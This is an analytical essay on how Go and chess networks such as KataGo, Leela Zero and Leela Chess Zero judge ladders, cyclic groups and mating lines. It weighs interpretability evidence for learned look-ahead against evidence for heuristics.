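In chess, transformers had overtaken convolutional networks by early 2024. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the policy of one of its transformers, without search, was 270 Elo points stronger than that of its best convolutional network and needed less computation. In Go, KataGo's first official version to support transformers was 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, according to the project's training site. Also according to the site, these transformers are stronger and more efficient than all the project's earlier networks.

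On 25 August, after another release made transformers run faster, the project added the first transformers to its main training run and began switching self-play to them. On 15 September it reported that training seemed fast and healthy, but that problems in training had probably left the new networks weaker than they should be. The highest-rated network in the run is now a transformer with, judging by its name, 11 blocks and 768 channels.

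No one seems to have published a test of these networks on ladders or cyclic groups. In its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" with the new network but gives no data. Complicated fights also need not involve ladders or cyclic groups.

The higher ratings don't show whether the networks still make mistakes about loops. KataGo's networks earn their ratings in games against one another, so a mistake they all share wouldn't lower any network's rating. According to the site, rating them this way might also inflate the ratings slightly.

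The new networks' training gives conflicting hints about whether they have the same blind spots. Until late August, convolutional networks played the run's self-play games, so the first transformers probably learned largely from those games and may have picked up the same wrong judgements. But KataGo has trained on cyclic positions since December 2022. In the Go Magic interview, Wu said this had corrected KataGo's judgement of the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, though he still considered the underlying problem unsolved. If the transformers also trained on these examples, they should at least handle familiar cyclic positions.

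A fair test would compare a transformer with one of KataGo's recent convolutional networks, such as the large one introduced in April 2026, and match their training data as closely as possible. For ladders, researchers would have to remove the ladder marks from the input and retrain both networks, because otherwise the solver would do most of the ladder reading. For loops, they could start with Wang and colleagues' pairs of closed and cut loops, which would take very little computation. Testing whether the transformer can withstand a new attack would take much longer, because it would require training an adversary against it.

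## What the two failures show about heuristics and look-ahead

A common summary of both failures, that Go networks recognise patterns but can't read ahead, is ambiguous because "pattern recognition" can mean several things. Some of them are close to what strong human players do, and each should lead to different mistakes.

### Four ways to judge a ladder

Suppose a network correctly predicts that Black can capture the white stone at C3 in a ladder. It could have arrived at this answer in at least four ways:

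1. It has memorised the shape. In the training games, Black usually captured the stone in corners like this one.
2. It uses a heuristic based on features that often accompany the right answer. For example, it might favour Black whenever Black is strong in the upper right.
3. It follows a procedure that is reliable only for some positions. Finding the nearest stone on the six diagonals works when there is a single stone ahead of the ladder, but several stones close together can defeat it.
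4. It looks ahead. Some of its activations represent later moves, such as White's run to D3 and Black's atari at E3, and its judgement depends on where those moves lead.

The third method also ignores later moves, so in a broad sense it is a heuristic too. The difference is that its errors have a boundary that somebody could state exactly. The four methods should leave different traces:

| Method | Behaviour that would suggest it | Internal evidence that would suggest it |
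|---|---|---|
| Memorised shape | Errors as soon as a position differs from the training examples | Separate features for separate positions |
| Heuristic | Errors wherever the usual clue is misleading, even in short fights | A feature for the clue that changes the judgement when researchers replace it |
| Partly reliable procedure | Almost no errors on one kind of position, consistent errors on another | Intermediate results, such as running totals, that change the judgement |
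| Look-ahead | Few errors on new combinations of familiar moves, more as the sequence gets longer | Representations of future moves that change the judgement |

We can learn little about which method a network uses from correct answers alone, because all four methods can get an ordinary ladder right. Moving the ladder elsewhere on the board doesn't help much either, since a convolutional network can recognise a memorised shape wherever it appears.

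Unfamiliar positions are a better test. *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, reports that Go engines failed almost completely on Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a famously difficult classical problem. The shapes were so unusual that the engines missed many of the key moves, and the fights required such precision that general knowledge was no help. This failure fits any of the first three methods, but it also fits look-ahead that reaches only a few moves.

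### Does Leela Zero read ladders out?

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du's case for simple heuristics rests partly on timing. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The network judges the ladder within its first five blocks.
2. Reading out a ladder takes at least one computing step per move, and a long ladder has dozens of moves.
3. The first five blocks and the entrance contain only 11 convolutions.
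4. The network therefore doesn't read the ladder out.

The first premise is too strong. Most of the breaker's influence passes through channel 118 in those blocks, but the channel looks nearly the same when there is no ladder on the board. It is one input to the judgement, and the network could still read the ladder in the 35 blocks that follow.

But Du's patching makes this unlikely. When Du copied channel 118 from a board with a breaker, the network treated a working ladder almost as if it were broken. The patch didn't change the channels that record the actual stones, so if the later blocks had played the ladder out from those stones, they would have found no breaker and corrected the mistake. They could still be reading the ladder, but only if they rely on channel 118 to locate the obstacles.

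The second premise is wrong for ladders, because a ladder repeats the same pattern every four moves, shifted one step along the diagonal. A convolution also carries information one diagonal step. A network that had learned the four moves as a unit could therefore cover four moves per convolution, or 44 moves in 11 convolutions. The calculation could also run backwards from the far end, with each point on the diagonal passing on whether a ladder reaching it would succeed.

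Reading is hard to distinguish from scanning here. A network that only searches the diagonal for the nearest stone would send a similar signal along the same path at the same speed. The two methods would also give the same answers on Du's boards, where every breaker is a single white stone in the ladder's path.

More complicated ladders could separate them. In the ladder from C3 with a white stone at Q16, for example, adding black stones at Q17 and R16 leaves a white stone as the nearest on the diagonals, so the scan still predicts an escape. But when White connects to Q16 by playing Q15 at move 50, the chain has just one liberty, at R15, and Black captures it. A network that consistently got such positions right would need a more elaborate scan or some form of reading. A conventional ladder solver could produce and label thousands of these positions.

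Du's results also hint that the part of Leela Zero that recognises the start of a ladder depends on shapes that were common in training. The network judged ladders well at only two starting lengths. A scan depends only on the stones ahead, so it should work equally well however much of the ladder is already on the board.

For the simple ladders that Du tested, a scan combined with this kind of recognition is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions. It also fits the finding that the move was unaffected by the channels that seemed to show the ladder playing out. The experiment doesn't show how Leela Zero handles harder ladders, or whether it can judge them at all.

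### Does KataGo read cyclic fights?

On Wang and colleagues' edited boards, cutting the loop changed the network's evaluation although the fight stayed the same, so the evaluation isn't based on reading the fight. Unlike the argument about ladders, this one doesn't depend on counting layers.

This argument is stronger than the one about ladders because it holds whatever mechanism the network uses, but it doesn't rule out all look-ahead. Any look-ahead has to stop somewhere and evaluate the position it has reached. KataGo's search examines real sequences of moves and still loses to these attacks, because the same network evaluates the positions at the end. Look-ahead of a few moves inside the network could fail in the same way. The edited boards show that the network uses a static judgement of the loop, but it may also use other methods.

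A defender of the network might accept all this and still object to calling its judgement superficial. If Wu is right, the network counts liberties correctly for every group without a large loop, including shapes that never occurred in training. Strong humans also count liberties in a capturing race, comparing the totals for each side instead of playing the race out in their heads. On this view, the network has a bug in its counting that training didn't fix because large loops are so rare.

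This is a good reply to the claim that the network only matches shapes. If the network counts correctly, its failure to read the fight is not a defect. But nobody has found such a count in the network, and the cruder rule that a connected group owns what it encloses would also fit the results on the edited boards.

A test could tell these explanations apart by keeping the loop closed and gradually giving the surrounding white groups more liberties. If the network counts the loop's two liberties as 20, it should start to rate the loop as dead once White has clearly more than 20. If it uses the cruder rule, it would keep rating the loop as safe.

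### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best evidence that a game-playing network can look ahead comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), examined a Leela Chess Zero network without search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test whether a square matters because a piece might move there later.

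The researchers wanted positions that are hard to solve at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move. They kept those that the main network solved but a weaker Leela network could not. This and some other filters left about 22,500.

In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so these are the first, second and third moves. If the network looks ahead, information on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

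They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle they found a small change to the board, such as an extra piece, that changed the main network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the main network's run on the changed board into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)).

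In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the squares the researchers had changed, had an average effect of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also traced how the information gets from h4 to g6. Each attention layer contains 24 heads, which compute separate sets of weights between squares. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting the weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

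Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. For instance, a rook head connects squares that a rook could travel between. The researchers took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's square. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

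Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's square from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The patching results show that the network uses this information, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. The puzzles are about 2.5% of the original set. In 83% of them, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and the effects were weaker in the other 17%. In a post about *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner writes that the mechanisms seem to be much less common in random positions.

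### How far ahead, and along how many lines?

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play, so they claimed to have found look-ahead but not search, which requires comparing several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their experiments in both respects.

Using longer puzzles, he found that the square of the fifth move often affects the network's choice, and the square of the seventh sometimes does. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The head in layer 12 also helps with these later moves, as long as the squares involved form a suitable pattern.

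Cruz then took 609 puzzles in which the network was roughly undecided between two good first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. One would expect this if the network compares the consequences of both moves, at least over a short distance.

One of Cruz's results fits less well with look-ahead. A player who works through a line has to consider the opponent's replies, but when the reply lands on a square of its own, patching that square has no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles. Cruz's probes did find information about these replies, so the network may use it in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect. He says he cannot determine whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

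Even on the most generous interpretation, looking ahead seven moves falls far short of the 63 moves in the ladder from C3. Look-ahead of this kind could cover a short capture in Go, but not a long ladder or a fight over a loop, unless the network also learned to treat repeated sequences as a unit.

### Could these be patterns several moves long?

A commenter on Jenner's post objects that the chess results don't require look-ahead. The network might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can return to h6 and block the mate. Such a network would also need to know whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would do just as much damage. On this account, the experiments show that the network uses information about the future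 move's square, but not that it found its answer by considering that move.

Jenner thinks there is a spectrum between heuristics and look-ahead. A network could learn the bishop's defence for these exact squares, for any rook mate on the h-file, for every rook mate, or for any attack that a piece can block. The more general the rule, the more it resembles an algorithm. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads take part in a wide range of positions. Cruz's later finding that one head handles both third and fifth moves supports this view.

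The commenter proposed an experiment that could help decide the matter. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate, leaving one tactical theme out of the checkmate examples but keeping it in the examples of good moves. A network that looks ahead could still predict the mate by following its own moves to the end, whereas one that relies on stored patterns would have no checkmate examples of that theme to draw on.

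Jenner expects that a narrow theme would carry over anyway if the two outputs share most of the network, so even a success might be open to dispute. Nobody seems to have run the experiment in chess or Go.

The depth of the computation provides weaker evidence. If a network worked through mating lines one move per layer, longer mates should depend more on deep layers. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Raising the rating made its deeper attention layers more important, but the shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one. This is little reason to doubt look-ahead in Leela, because Maia-3 is a different network and Litman measured the effect of changing the rating, not the depth of the computation at a fixed rating.

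### How one network can do both

A residual network computes a move's final score by combining contributions from all its blocks. Training adjusts the blocks only to make the total right as often as possible. Heuristics may be enough in a quiet position, but in a sharp one look-ahead may add to the score of a surprising move. If a contrary heuristic is stronger, another move will still score higher.

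*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, documents this in the same chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The researchers read out a policy after every layer. In one mate-in-two puzzle, greedy captures ranked highest in the early layers, a check at layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and the correct knight sacrifice in the final output. In many other puzzles, the correct move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output.

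They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, repeated the look-ahead tests on them, and found that look-ahead still worked. The third move's square had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

The late layers had discarded the result in favour of safer play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one in 68.3%. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of them.

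In these positions, the search that supplies Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training would have rewarded that move if the positions had come up. The preference for safety is probably a rule that works in most training games but fails in unusual positions, much like KataGo's tendency to treat cyclic groups as safe.

A newer Leela network provides a close parallel to the edited Go boards. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, analysed a position where White can checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave the mate 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the mating move to 91.7%. Suppressing the early feature that detects that pawn had almost the same effect.

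In another position, Lin and colleagues recovered the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described. So an irrelevant stone or pawn can change the output of a network that looks ahead in other positions. The edited loops show how KataGo evaluates those positions, but not others.

They also leave open whether there are "forgotten" loops, which KataGo's middle layers correctly rate as dead but its later layers rate as safe. Researchers could look for them by feeding the middle layers' activations directly into the value head. They would probably find few, because large loops were so rare in the original training that the network had little reason to learn to judge them. But if such loops exist, the fault would be in how the network combines its judgements.

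The chess and Go results differ partly because the researchers chose their positions differently. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that a weaker network couldn't solve, because these were likely to require look-ahead. Du wanted a narrow task that would be easy to analyse, so chose the simplest ladders. Nobody seems to have applied the chess method to Go, for instance by collecting life-and-death problems that a strong network solves without search and a weaker one doesn't.

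Du had expected Go to be a better place than chess to find general algorithms. Go has one type of piece and a large board, so a concept like liberties has to work everywhere, whereas a chess network can get far by learning what each piece is worth on each square. But liberties may be what KataGo gets wrong, which is awkward for Du's expectation.

### A missing concept or a slightly wrong one?

When the attack became known, some people took it as evidence that neural networks don't form real concepts. Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, argues that deep learning is "not a technique that at all entails conceptual depth". He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who told the Financial Times that we had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Russell later co-authored the chess study that found learned look-ahead. The criticism and the finding are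 compatible, since a network can look ahead in some situations and lack a sound concept in others.

The argument that KataGo lacks the concept of a living group starts from the definition that a group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, whatever its shape. Someone who understands this may misread a difficult fight, but won't change their mind about whether a group is alive because two stones swap colours where it makes no difference. They also don't need a separate lesson for each kind of loop, as KataGo seemed to during adversarial training.

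However, KataGo judges living and dead groups extremely well in ordinary games, including in many positions that never occurred in its training. It is hard to see how it could do that with no concept of a living group. Its errors with loops are also specific, and often disappear when someone cuts the loop.

Human players also use unreliable rules. For example, the diagonal-point rule for false eyes fails for the two-headed dragon, but players who use it still have a concept of an eye.

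*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post, takes a position between these two. Its author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors would learn living groups and liberties robustly, because Go has so few basic concepts. The author thinks KataGo instead learned something very similar to these concepts that worked in training but not under attack. The post treats this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts.

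According to the post, how serious this is depends on what is wrong. KataGo might have almost the right concept, with "one or two bugs" that adversarial training could remove. Or it might have a huge number of small misjudgements, and however many of them the developers fix, a new attack will always succeed.

The author also doubted Wu's explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems where a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because if KataGo handles inside liberties well and fails only when there is a large loop, the loop must be the problem.

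Wu's reply convincingly identifies the trigger, but several bugs could share that trigger. The later attacks, one of which didn't involve a loop, suggest that there were more than one or two bugs. But loops account for most of the successful attacks, so the errors are not spread evenly over the game. Training on some loops also helped somewhat with others, which wouldn't have happened if the network had stored each case separately.

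The most plausible reading is that KataGo judges whether a group is alive using several overlapping rules, which agree in ordinary positions but conflict when the group forms a loop. A human's rules of thumb can also conflict, but a human who notices this can return to the definition and check whether the opponent can capture the group. KataGo can check only by searching, and if the search stops before the capture, it evaluates the position with the same rules.
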